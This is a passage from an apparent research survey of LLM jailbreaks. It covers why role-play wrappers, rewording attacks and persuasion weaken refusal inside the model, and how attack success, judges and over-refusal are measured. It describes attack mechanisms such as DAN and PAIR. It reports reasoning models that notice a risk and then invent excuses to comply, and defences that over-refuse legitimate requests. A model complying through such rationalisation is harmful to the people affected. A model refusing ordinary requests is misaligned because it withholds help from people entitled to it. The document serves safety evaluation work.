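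One experiment compared a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, including some that the model had wrongly answered or refused. At the end of the user's message, the states grouped mainly by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, the states grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so those same requests now resembled the harmless ones that it would answer. Over-refusal showed the reverse pattern, as the model refused some requests that it had represented as harmless.

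Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harm direction represented harm. They ended each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. It tended to switch to "Certainly" when the researchers added the harm direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

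In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that the test counted "No" as a refusal, although a model that truly refuses declines to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing the words models use when they refuse. They left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining. The objection weakens the claim about what the refusal direction means, but it doesn't affect the finding that the harm direction changed the model's answer.

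Jailbreak prompts produced a low refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. Persuasion prompts seem to be among these. A detector that read Qwen2's own harm signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. The model that answered these requests therefore still contained much of the information needed to recognise them as harmful.

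Other jailbreaks do weaken the harm signal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured it at the end of the user's instruction and found that successful jailbreaks lowered it in most of the models they tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The attacks that lowered it most, which used poems or added distracting tasks, weren't the most successful. A weaker harm signal may help a jailbreak, but evidently other things matter too.

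Different attacks may work in different ways, which would make these results easier to reconcile. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The DAN persona, which is a wrapper around the request, left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, lowered the harm signal itself. An attack that disguised the request as computer code lowered both signals. So the model seems to have recognised the harm in the wrapped request, which fits the competing objectives explanation. It recognised less harm in the rewritten request, which suggests that it read the request as innocent or that its training had not covered such requests.

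PAIR prompts raised the refusal signal, but the model answered them anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction determines whether a model refuses.

Chua and colleagues also looked at the first 32 tokens of each reply. For both DAN and PAIR attacks, the hidden states now resembled those of ordinary harmful answers, with strong harm and refusal signals. These signals became strong after the model had started answering, apparently too late to stop it. By then the model was processing its own harmful text, which is easier to recognise as harmful than a disguised request. The finding still suggests that an innocent reading of a request could be corrected partway through the answer, and Chua and colleagues based a training method on it.

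### What role-play changes inside a model

The most detailed study of wrappers is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026). The team took 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and type of answer. If the harmful request were for the bakery's secret recipe, its counterpart might ask for an ordinary sponge recipe in almost the same words. Comparing the two helps to separate the model's response to harm from its response to the subject.

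They then placed the requests in four role-play wrappers that each gave the model a professional role and a reason to discuss the activity. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With the wrappers, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

The 41.0% came from Gemma 2 on HarmBench and may understate how often that model refused. In this part of the study, the researchers mostly detected refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases. By that method, Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests, but in a separate run on about half of them, with a language model as the judge, it refused 98.8%. The wrappers have a large effect on either measure.

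#### Measuring how much of the harm signal survives

To see what had changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their benign counterparts. They call this difference the harmful-benign contrast. They calculated it for both plain and wrapped requests, then measured how much of the plain contrast remained in the wrapped version.

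Their projection score is the dot product of the two contrasts, divided by the squared length of the plain one. To find the dot product, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. In symbols, where **r** is the plain contrast and **d** is the wrapped one:

score = (**d** · **r**) / |**r**|²

Real contrasts have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the score works. Suppose the plain contrast is (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4. If the wrapped contrast is (1.6, 0.3), the dot product is 1.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.2 and the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8, so most of the original contrast remains. If the wrapped contrast is (0.2, 0.5), the dot product is 0.4 and the score is 0.1, so almost none of the original contrast remains.

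In the second case, the contrast is shorter and points in a different direction, and either change can lower the score. Both changes occurred in the real models. In Gemma 2, for example, the contrast just before the answer was only about a quarter as long as it was for plain requests, and it pointed well away from its original direction.

The researchers calculated the score once over the words of the request and once over the markers just before the model's answer. The table gives the results for AdvBench. The scores come from requests that the model refused when plain but not when wrapped, except in the last column, where it refused both versions.

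| Model | Refused when plain | Refused when wrapped | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins | Score where the answer begins, if refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | no refusals |

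In the three models that still refused some wrapped requests, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 where the response began. When these models refused despite the wrapper, the score where the response began was 0.26–0.30. The HarmBench results followed the same pattern. The models thus still distinguished harmful from benign requests while reading them, but much less of that distinction remained when they began to respond.

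Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The name suggests that a safety signal weakens as it is passed along, but the study hasn't shown this. A model reads from left to right, so instructions placed after the request cannot change the hidden states at the request. This guarantees part of the high score there.

The groups of requests that models still refused were also small. With one wrapper, for example, Llama refused only 4 of the 457 AdvBench requests in the comparison. The researchers repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with a common reference for both outcomes, and the score where the answer began was still higher for refused requests.

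The plain prompts for Llama and the two Qwen models included a standard system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, but the wrapped prompts did not. Some of the change in those models could come from the missing message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so neither its plain nor its wrapped prompts had one, and it showed the same pattern. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although Gemma is only one model.

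#### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

The researchers next divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions that set the task and the form of the answer. They tested every combination on 457 of the requests, this time handling system messages the same way throughout. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

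| What surrounded the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part of the wrapper had a modest effect alone. If these effects had simply added up, the full wrapper would have produced harmful answers about 35% of the time, but it produced them 80% of the time. A persona alone did very little, which suggests that role-play is not enough to override a model's safety training. The closing instructions had the largest effect of any single part, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts, because they specify most directly what the model should write.

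The size of the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions is uncertain. When the researchers included Qwen3, the judge model marked about 16% of responses as uncertain. If all of those labels were wrong in the least favourable direction, adding a scenario to the closing instructions would still increase harmful answers by about 10 percentage points, but it would no longer be clear that the two reinforced each other. When the prompt already included a persona, they didn't reinforce each other even on the original labels, perhaps because few refusals remained.

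In a smaller test, the researchers kept the request and the rest of the prompt fixed and changed only whether the scenario asked Llama to explain how to do something or to analyse it. Llama refused all 32 sampled requests when asked to explain, but when asked to analyse, it gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of them, depending on the wording. A model has some reason to treat a request for analysis differently, because it has more innocent uses. But the judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful goal. Llama therefore went beyond an innocent reading by also supplying help that an innocent analyst might not need.

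#### Restoring the refusal

If the faded contrast helps cause the jailbreak, restoring the original contrast should make the model refuse again. In the two-number example, the contrast was (2, 0) for plain requests and (0.2, 0.5) for wrapped ones, so the missing part is (1.8, −0.5). Chowdhury and colleagues added the corresponding difference to the hidden states just before the answer and left the prompt unchanged. With the best settings, Llama then refused all the wrapped AdvBench requests that it had previously answered.

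This result is good evidence that the hidden states at that point influence refusal. It is weaker evidence that the edit would work as a general remedy, because the researchers calculated it from the same requests they tested it on and reported the best of many settings. The edit also failed in some cases. With Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99 percentage points for one wrapper but by only 0.2 points for another.

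They then tested a related edit, which reversed the average effect of adding the scenario, on requests they hadn't used to calculate that average. In prompts without a persona, harmful answers fell by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. However, refusals of the benign counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In those two models, the edit largely made refusal more likely whether or not the request was harmful.

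*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a smaller Qwen model, under a different attack in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. Adding a harm direction restored refusal for 71–83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40–50% of benign ones. When the researchers only read the signal to flag requests, they flagged every harmful one and no benign ones. The model therefore had the information to tell them apart, and the difficulty was in making it refuse only the harmful ones.

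A narrower edit to Llama looked more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points, and refusals of wrapped benign requests barely changed. But only 14% of the answers to those benign requests had been useful in the first place, and more than half were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so the test can't show whether the edit would leave good answers intact.

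#### How far the findings extend

The main study used four small, open models and four wrappers that the researchers wrote themselves. They found the same drop in score with program-generated role-play prompts, which worked on 46–62% of the requests they tried, and in Llama 3.1 70B. But the 70B model was much harder to jailbreak. With one wrapper, the 8B model's refusals fell to 8.5%, while the 70B model still refused 64.8% of the requests.

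Leading commercial models may differ further. Fixed wrappers had almost stopped working on the Anthropic models that Franco tested in 2026, and outside researchers can't read those models' hidden states. The role-play study is best read as an explanation of how wrappers work when they succeed.

### Reasoning models that notice the risk

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider a misleading request. Reasoning made little difference in the role-play study. On 257 wrapped AdvBench requests, Qwen3 gave harmful answers 97.4% of the time with reasoning turned off and 91.1% with it turned on.

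In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. One model judged whether each final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning before it had explicitly identified a risk. In most of the unsafe cases, the reasoning had identified one. The researchers call it self-jailbreaking when a model recognises the danger but then generates reasons to answer anyway. This accounted for 93.7% of the unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1.

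They found that the models did this in three ways. In 57–59% of cases, the model treated a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. In 37–41%, it supplied an innocent explanation for the request, such as that the user might be a student. In the remaining 2–5%, it was confused by complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt.

The second group resembles the mass-mailing case in the Talos logs, where the model also supplied its own excuse. These responses are harder to explain as innocent readings, because the models first identified the harmful interpretation and then replaced it with a more convenient one, partly creating the ambiguity themselves.

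The 93.7% is a share of unsafe answers only. To judge how much noticing a risk helps, we would also need to know how often DeepSeek-R1 noticed one and then refused. If the model mentions a risk in response to nearly every prompt in the collection, nearly all its unsafe answers would follow such a mention, whatever effect the mention had.

In the Wharton persuasion experiments, compliance fell sharply when a model's reasoning described the user's tactic, which is some evidence that recognition can help. This is compatible with the earlier finding because those models had recognised a risk rather than a tactic. Many legitimate questions involve some risk, so models have learned to answer many of them with a warning. Flattery or pressure is a better reason to suspect the user.

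Role-play can produce the same gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this gap using the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people set aside their own standards when they do harm. Some models acknowledged the risk in their reasoning but still complied with the harmful request.

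Qin and colleagues found that malicious personas made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but benign personas made them behave more safely than they did without any role. This suggests that models follow the character they are given, since a conscientious character would also refuse. If role-play simply took models outside their refusal training, both kinds of persona would be expected to make them less safe.

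## How is the success of a jailbreak measured?

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on which harmful requests the researchers test, which system they attack, how many attempts they allow, and who or what judges the answers. Changing any of these choices can shift the ASR by tens of percentage points, even if the attack stays the same.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two published results. QueryAttack, which turns a request into a kind of database query, had a reported ASR of 82.2%, while the past-tense attack had 88.0%. These figures can't show which attack works better, because the past-tense attack was tested with different requests, on GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and with up to 20 attempts per request.

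### The harmful requests

Most studies take their requests from a few public test sets.

| Test set | Year | Harmful requests | How it scores an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Success if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 400 | A model trained for the task labels most answers as success or failure |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100, plus 100 harmless ones on similar topics | A general-purpose model follows written instructions to label each answer |
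| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | A model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 |

StrongREJECT was designed to stop researchers from counting empty answers as successes. A refusal scores 0. For any other answer, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is their average. If the bakery's assistant gave exact quantities (5 for specificity) but a doubtful method (3 for convincingness), the score would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A paragraph about the joys of baking would score close to 0, although AdvBench's original check would count it as a success.

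Researchers often take the requests from a test set but score the answers with a different judge, so readers can't tell from the test set's name alone how the answers were scored. Fang and colleagues, for example, used AdvBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge.

These sets are old and public, and developers have had time to train against them. If two models refuse nearly everything in a set, their scores will look the same even if one is much more resistant. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calls this a ceiling effect.

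The requests can still reveal differences when researchers combine them with strong attacks. Fang and colleagues used AdvBench requests and measured ASRs from 0% to 94% on GPT-5.1, depending on the attack. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) mainly used HarmBench and measured ASRs from 0% to 68.5% on OpenAI's o1-mini. They also ran two further experiments to check whether newer models did better only because they had seen HarmBench during training. They concluded that this couldn't explain the improvement, but the newest models they tested dated from 2025.

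JailbreakBench is too small to measure the most resistant models precisely. It has 100 requests, so each success raises the ASR by one percentage point, whereas fixed templates succeeded on Opus 4.8 only 0.17% of the time in Franco's tests. StrongREJECT's scoring method may have remained more useful than its requests, since researchers can apply it to answers from any test set.

The measured success rate can also depend on which requests are used. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) ran the same nine attacks on one model with requests from two sets, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench, and used the same judge for both. The share of prompts the model did not refuse was 58.1% for MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% for AdvBench. Adjusting for the subjects of the requests reduced the gap from 15.3 to 11.4 percentage points, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

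A good test set should also exclude requests that models would answer without a jailbreak, as Dolly did in Shen and colleagues' study. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started from four existing sets and kept only requests that well-aligned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused when asked plainly. It also removed duplicates and requests already wrapped in stories, which left 342 requests in 12 categories.

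### The target system

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, nine of them commercial and five open. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 51% for Vicuna 7B, an early open model. Commercial models generally did better, partly because their providers' moderation systems blocked some attacks. Because some models had these filters and others didn't, the gap doesn't measure how well each model learned to refuse.

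An attack success rate (ASR) is easiest to interpret when researchers specify the exact model version, its system prompt and any filters around it, because a provider could change the result by updating a filter without changing the model.

### The number of attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

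1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 10 attempts about 18% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Researchers could truthfully report either 2% or 87% for the same attack, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose an attack always works on 2% of requests and never works on the rest. Its success rate is 2% after one attempt per request and still 2% after 100.

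Fang and colleagues saw a small example of this when they traced the past-tense attack on three requests, using both the original program and their own version. In both versions, two of the requests succeeded within three rewordings and the third failed all 20 times.

Xu and colleagues measured the same effect on a larger scale. They used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. With AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses a model to invent strategies, all ten prompts gave the same result for nine of the questions, so trying again would have helped the attacker little on those. With ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and puts it inside another task, results varied on all 12 questions, so repeated attempts would have helped much more.

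Attacks such as PAIR and TAP also use each reply to refine the next prompt, so a later attempt may be more likely to work than the first. But in a deployed system, the provider may close the account after repeated attempts. The formula is a useful first estimate, but the true figure can be higher or lower.

Attempts also cost money. On Llama 3 8B, Xu and colleagues found that an attack using fixed code templates needed an average of 889 tokens per harmful goal, while PAIR needed about 74,000. An attacker could try the templates many times for the price of one PAIR run, so some tests of current products measure cost as well as success.

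By the same arithmetic, a small test may not rule out a low success rate. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, one attempt on each of 100 requests has about a 5% chance of producing no successes, since 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 3%.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each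 request instead of stopping at the first.

### Judges and their mistakes

The simplest judge is a keyword check, which searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It is fast and takes little compute, but it counts nonsense as a success and misses refusals phrased in unexpected words. Results can also vary widely between keyword checks. When Chen and colleagues applied two of them to the same answers from Vicuna, which they had attacked with machine-optimised suffixes, one gave an ASR of 0% and the other 93%.

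Most recent studies use a language model as the judge because it can assess an answer's content. The judge should compare the answer with the original request, as Xu and colleagues recommend, since rewording the request may change its meaning.

Model judges also disagree. Chen and colleagues compared 19 judges, including the keyword checks, on answers to DeepInception, an attack that places a request inside nested stories. The ASR ranged from 2% with Google's ShieldGemma to 96% with Claude Sonnet 4. The judges agreed almost perfectly on another attack, AutoDAN, with ASRs between 49% and 51%. Judges that agree on one attack may therefore disagree on another. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the ASRs from two recent safety judges differed by about 30% for two open models.

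#### How a story can mislead the judge

A fictional frame can mislead the judge as well as the model under attack. If the model's answer is a story that contains a working recipe, the judge may classify it as harmless fiction.

Bin Safi tested how much this matters with 100 harmful requests, nine kinds of attack and eight judge models. Each judge received the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5 7B and the same instructions to label each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 24.8% with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

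The small judges mostly identified plain refusals correctly, but they tended to label harmful answers as evasions. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 26 compliant answers among those written as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B identified none of the 26, while gpt-oss-20b identified them all. Llama also identified only 3 of the 45 compliant past-tense answers that the reference judge found.

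The instructions may have contributed to these errors. They defined evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or general education *without harmful detail*, but the small judges apparently labelled fictional responses as evasion even when they contained harmful detail. Bin Safi suggests that requiring a one-word answer made this more likely, because the judge could not reason first, but did not test that explanation.

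Overall agreement can hide the problem. On 900 answers from another model, Gemma 3 12B, Llama agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time but labelled no answers as compliant. Most of the answers were refusals, so Llama could agree often while missing every successful attack. A researcher who relied on Llama would have reported an ASR of 0%, compared with 14.2% from the reference judge. Bin Safi therefore recommends publishing how often a judge used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the error.

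The judges disagreed less when the three worst were excluded, but the highest compliance rate was still about twice the lowest on the Qwen answers and 2.7 times the lowest on the Gemma answers. Human annotators marked 27.1% of a sample of the Qwen answers as compliant, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge, so the reference judge may also have missed successful attacks.

#### Checking judges against people

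Two larger comparisons with human labels seem to contradict each other. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the best judge was a group of model agents that examined each answer from several angles. Its overall ASR was within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure, while that of a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66 points. Xu and colleagues noticed that judges often relied on superficial cues, such as an eager opening, and made mistakes when the harmful content appeared in fiction.

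*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four common judges against 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models and found that the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge, for example, was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests.

The difference probably comes largely from which answers the researchers chose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals, the easiest cases. Its main comparison then balanced harmful and harmless answers. The low accuracy shows that judges are often wrong about difficult answers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about half of all answers.

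Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. StrongREJECT was meant to give such answers a low score. Some apparent judge error may therefore be disagreement about the definition.

Using several judges doesn't always help, because they can share the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost all the judges agreed with each other but people disagreed with them. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. But a test built this way could leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, because they are hard to judge.

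### Comparing results across studies

The best way to compare attacks is to run them all under the same conditions, but this takes work because each research team publishes its own code or none. Fang and colleagues automated the process with three AI agents. One reads a paper and plans the program, another writes it, and a third checks it against the plan. Their system, Jailbreak Foundry, reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each.

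To check the reproductions, Fang and colleagues first matched each paper's original settings as closely as they could. The new ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but the average was this small only because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the differences ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it.

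Small details of the program could change the ASR considerably. For five attacks, the agents worked once from the paper alone and once from both the paper and the original code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. A low ASR from a reproduced attack may therefore mean that the researchers left something out rather than that the target model has improved.

The results for TAP show how much a single attack's rate can change.

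| Target | Requests | ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 94% | Original published result |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 86% | Fang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | AdvBench | 0% | Fang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 342 filtered requests | 56% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 342 filtered requests | 7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Fable 5.1 | 7,826 requests | 9% | Franco |

The results for TAP differ so much that a reader who saw only one of them could conclude that it breaks almost any model (from the original result) or that it no longer works (from the GPT-5.1 result). The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is especially striking, but differences in the requests, judges and attack settings may have contributed to it, along with any improvement in the model.

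Averages across attacks can also mislead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average ASR of 9% across the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry. Half of the attacks never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so a model's worst result may matter more than its average.

Attacks that reworded the request had an average success rate of 39% across Jailbreak Foundry's ten models, compared with 60% for attacks that used roles, stories and similar wrappers. This is weak evidence that rewording is less effective in general, because only three of the 30 attacks used it.

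Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier studies and found that 20 assessed attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. They built a wider set of measurements, Security Cube, which also covers cost, consistency and whether prompts written for one model work on another. They used it to test 13 attacks and five defences.

These measurements can distinguish between attacks with similar success rates. GPTFuzzer, which varies existing jailbreak templates, had an average ASR of 52%, and an attack based on persuasion averaged 49%. When the researchers wrote prompts for one model and used them on another, GPTFuzzer succeeded 8% of the time and persuasion 36%. The second test used different target models, so the size of each drop is approximate, but persuasion seems to depend less on the weaknesses of a particular model than GPTFuzzer does.

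### Adapting the test to the model

Wang and colleagues propose replacing fixed test sets with Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for prompts that a model handles safely about half the time. Requests that the model always refuses or always answers reveal little about where its safety training starts to fail.

They borrowed a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which places test-takers and questions on one scale. If a model has ability θ and a prompt has difficulty β, the probability that the model passes is:

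P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability equals the difficulty, its probability of passing is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, the probability is about 73%. For harmful requests, passing means refusing.

Wang and colleagues gave nine open models a large collection of prompts, making 40 attempts at each prompt, and used the results to estimate how difficult each prompt was. They could then place a new model on the same scale. If the new model was much stronger or weaker than the original nine, a search program combined requests with framings such as role-play until it found prompts near the new model's boundary. The original nine models then tried these prompts to keep all the results on one scale.

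The method extended the range of the test. Three of the five new models were better at refusing harmful requests than any of the original nine, and the program found about 50 suitable prompts for each.

However, one scale may be too simple for jailbreaks. The formula assumes that a prompt which is harder for one model is also harder for the others. Jailbreak Foundry's results suggest otherwise, since attacks disguised as code, queries or other formal documents succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2% on gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues' predictions for harmful requests typically missed the observed pass rates by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, while chance alone would explain errors of about 8 points. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the method's performance on leading commercial models is unknown.

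### Testing defences for over-refusal

Security Cube scores a defence by how much of the original ASR it removes:

defence success rate = (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / ASR without defence

A defence that reduces the ASR from 80% to 20% scores 75%. Like the measures in Chu and colleagues' comparison, this measure would give a perfect score to a defence that refused every message. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, using the same version and settings of the defence that they used against the attacks. Otherwise, a developer could report the ASR from a strict setting and the over-refusal rate from a lenient one.

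Ordinary tests of ability are a poor way to check whether a defence makes a model refuse legitimate requests. Xu and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested had little effect on performance on mathematics, logic and questions about American football. But these questions don't resemble harmful requests, so a defence could leave the scores unchanged and still make the model refuse legitimate questions from a locksmith or a crime novelist.

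Researchers have built test sets from harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of them, including questions about how to "kill" a computer program, along with 200 unsafe requests for comparison. OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-written prompts, including a harder subset of roughly 1,000. JailbreakBench also has 100 harmless requests for this purpose, which match the topics of its harmful ones.

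Wang and colleagues scored models separately on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, and their results show why one score isn't enough. Of the five new models, Falcon-H1R 7B was the best on the first measure and the worst on the second. The researchers estimate that it would refuse 96% of the time on a harmful prompt that an average reference model refuses half the time. But it would answer only 10% of the time on a harmless prompt that an average reference model answers half the time. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 73% and 61%. Falcon would rank well ahead on a test of jailbreaks alone, although many users would find Olmo more useful.

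For reframing attacks, the harmless test requests should use the same kinds of frame as the attacks. A defence that refused all role-play could do well on XSTest, whose questions are mostly phrased plainly, and still refuse a customer who asked the bakery's assistant to play a retired baker and explain how to make a sponge cake.

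## Does a rewritten prompt still ask for the same harm?

When a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version, the rewording may have got past the model's refusal training, or it may have changed the request's meaning to something the model should answer. A researcher who only counts refusals can't tell these cases apart.

The results for THREAT, an automated rewriting system, illustrate the problem. *Adversarial Reframing* (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026) used it to reword 1,390 prompts about information hazards, such as identity theft and unauthorised access to data. GPT-4o refused 846 of the original prompts (61%) but only 15 of the rewritten ones (1%). On three other sets of prompts, refusals fell from 37–60% to less than 1%.

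THREAT searches for wording that raises a safety score, which is a model's rating of how safe a prompt looks, while keeping the text within a set range of similarity. The score rises equally whether the new wording disguises a harmful goal or drops it, so only the similarity range makes THREAT less likely to produce harmless questions.

The choice of scoring model also affects the refusal count. GPT-4o refused 302 original prompts about discrimination. It refused only 2 of the rewrites when it had scored their safety itself, but 22 when GPT-5 had scored them. Sakib and colleagues attribute the increase to GPT-5's stricter scoring. The increase may also be partly because a model seldom refuses a prompt it has already rated as safe.

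### How far a prompt can drift

Sakib and colleagues measured the similarity of two prompts by using BERT, an older language model, to turn each one into a list of numbers, and then taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which means that the prompts have nothing in common by this measure. THREAT accepted any rewrite that scored between 0.05 and 0.98, a range that excludes near copies but allows rewrites that have almost nothing in common with the original by this measure.

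One passage in the paper describes a comparison with the original prompt, but the formal objective and the published algorithm compare each version with the one before it, so small changes can add up. Suppose each version has a similarity of 0.9 to the one before it, an angle of about 26 degrees. If every change went in the same direction, the third version would be about 78 degrees from the original, with a similarity of only 0.2, and the fourth would have a similarity below zero. The limits would allow this, though real rewrites are unlikely to drift so steadily.

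A tighter range would be of limited help, because this kind of similarity reflects a prompt's subject more than its purpose. For example, "How can I copy the bakery's cake?" and "How can the bakery stop people copying its cake?" share most of their words but have opposite purposes.

Sakib and colleagues illustrate their method with a question that went through five rewrites. The table summarises each version.

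| Version | What the question is about | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Using cultural studies to promote hate speech | 0.05 |
| 1 | Subtly encouraging division | 0.15 |
| 2 | Influencing opinion in ways that might accidentally cause division | 0.20 |
| 3 | Stressing differences over common ground | 0.45 |
| 4 | Presenting contrasting viewpoints within a society | 0.70 |
| 5 | How misunderstanding the field might cause division, and how to prevent it | 0.80 |

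They write that every version keeps the core intent of the original. But the last version asks for help preventing the harm that the first was meant to cause, so its high safety score seems about right. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on attacks and defences, describes a stricter check that fails a rewrite if it replaces harmful help with prevention, criticism or general discussion. The grading instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) similarly give no credit to answers that offer only ethical alternatives or general harmless information.

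If a developer treated version 5 as a jailbreak and trained a model to refuse it, the model would also refuse teachers and moderators who have a good reason to ask. One example can't show how often THREAT's prompts move this far from the original request, so it is better to examine the answers to them.

### What the answers contained

Each dataset includes examples of safe and unsafe answers. Sakib and colleagues measured whether GPT-4o's answers to the rewritten prompts were closer to the safe or the unsafe examples. They list results for five topics in the set on system risks, such as privacy breaches and operational failures. Of the 499 answers, 234 (47%) were closer to the safe examples. Nearly all of these would count as successful attacks if only refusals counted as failures.

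This doesn't mean that 47% of the answers were harmless. Suppose the bakery's safe example is an ordinary sponge recipe and the unsafe one is the secret recipe. Both mention flour, butter, eggs and an oven. An answer could reveal the secret ingredient and still be closer to the safe example, because one word barely affects the score. A vague answer could also be closer to the unsafe example without containing anything useful.

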